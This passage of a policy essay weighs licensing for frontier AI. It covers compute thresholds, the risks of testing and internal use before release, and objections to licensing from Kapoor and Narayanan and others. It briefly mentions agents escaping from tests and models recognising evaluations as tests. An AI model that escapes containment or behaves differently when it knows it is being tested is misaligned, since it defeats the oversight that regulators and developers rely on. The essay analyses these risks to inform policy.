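The second half of that prediction has come true. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the California and New York laws do, those models are not "frontier models" in either state. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one larger model, but the laws would not require it to publish transparency reports for the smaller ones or to report incidents involving only them.

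Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in

log 10 / log 3 = about 2.1 years.

By then the lower threshold would also catch many ordinary models. Computing power is still useful as a first filter, since very large training runs deserve attention and are hard to hide. A regulator would also need the authority to add models based on what they can do, which the European Commission already has. The classified hacking test in the June order could identify such models for one kind of danger, but only after training.

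### Danger before release

A developer usually trains a model, tests it, uses it for its own programming and research, and gives partners access before selling it. A licence required only for release would leave all the earlier steps unregulated, as if a government licensed the sale of electricity but not the operation of the reactor. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK without going on general sale. In the months before release, a thief could also steal a model's weights, or an agent could escape from a test.

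A slow release licence might even make this worse. During a three-month review, the developer could keep using its most capable model internally, including to help train the next one. Outsiders would know less about what AI could do, and defenders would have less time with the model unless the regulator gave them early access.

New York's law partly addresses internal use by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. A summary could therefore arrive well after the company started relying on a model. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before such use, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after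 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately.

Requiring testing before internal use is sensible, but testing is also a risk, as the July attack showed. Licensing rules would therefore have to cover how tests are run, both at developers and at outside institutes such as AISI. For example, they could require a reason for any internet connection and someone who can stop the model while it is running. Rules for pathogen laboratories are most useful here, because they apply before anyone knows how dangerous a sample is.

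### The case against licensing

In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of what they call extraordinary intervention. The government restricts an activity because of harm it expects rather than harm that has occurred. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders. They accept that such measures are sometimes right, but argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

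Licensing against misuse clearly has the first two marks. Licensing against accidents has the first but hardly the second, because a developer is responsible for what its own model does during training or testing. Whether a licence has the third depends on who creates it. CSIS reports that in June, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the federal government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A licensing law passed by Congress could at least set the standard in advance and give the company a hearing, so it might be less extraordinary than what the government already does.

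Licensing may also entrench the largest companies. If a licence cost $50 million, a company with yearly revenue of $5 billion would spend 1 percent of that revenue on it, while a company with yearly revenue of $50 million would spend all of it. With fewer developers, more customers would rely on the same models and be exposed to the same flaws. Legislators can exempt small companies, which is reasonable while only rich companies can train frontier models, but once small companies can train them too, the exemption would let some frontier developers operate without a licence.

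Kapoor and Narayanan's most serious objection is that controls would escalate. To keep a capability away from attackers, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, and might then require approval for each release, control what researchers publish or limit where they work. They ask supporters of licensing where they would stop. Governments would face the same demand with each new technology, whereas they did not have to rebuild nuclear controls every few years.

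This worry has some historical support, but escalation is not inevitable. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Legislators narrowed it through the ordinary process that Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect, and the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

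Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so checking before release matters more for these models than for any others. But the best ones are Chinese, and an American licence would not bind their developers. A ban on American releases would take useful models from researchers and small businesses, and attackers could still download Chinese ones.

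This kind of control is also brittle. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and that the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. Anthropic's figures show that the same problem can develop gradually, since frontier models have already fallen below the legal threshold without any single breakthrough.

These last two objections are much stronger against nonproliferation than against safety licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors to keep them safe, not to prevent other countries from having them, so its inspections remain worthwhile even when France builds another reactor. Similarly, a licence that required careful testing and secure weights would reduce the chance of an accident at the licensed developer even if a rival abroad had an equally capable model. It would do little to stop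 attackers who used the rival's model.

Others object that no regulator knows enough to approve a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, opposes requiring AI models to be approved as new medicines are. Drug regulators have clinical trials, while an AI regulator would have to rely on tests that models may recognise as tests. If it approved a dangerous model, the licence would give false comfort, as Japan's reactor licences did before the Fukushima accident. For now, this is a good reason to license companies on their precautions before trying to certify that their models are safe.

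### Resilience, alone or with a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience instead. Besides stronger defences against hacking, they want companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully and governments to use AI to judge which new compounds are riskiest. These defences work whether an attacker uses a Chinese model, a stolen model or no AI, and they do not depend on a computing threshold.

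But some harms are too large to recover from, and resilience does less to prevent accidents at developers. Better hospital software, for example, would limit the damage from an escaped agent but would not make a company watch its tests more carefully.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat resilience and government checks as compatible. They write that government testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and that both sides agree on transparency and auditing. The June order combines resilience and government checks on a small scale. Besides providing for early access to models, it set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

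A licence could make the early access compulsory and use the waiting period for patching. Its length would then depend on how fast the slowest important defenders can act. If a large software company needs a week to write a patch and a rural hospital needs two months to install it, a 30-day delay protects the company's other customers but leaves the hospital exposed. Funding the hospital's technical staff might reduce that exposure more cheaply than delaying every new model for longer.
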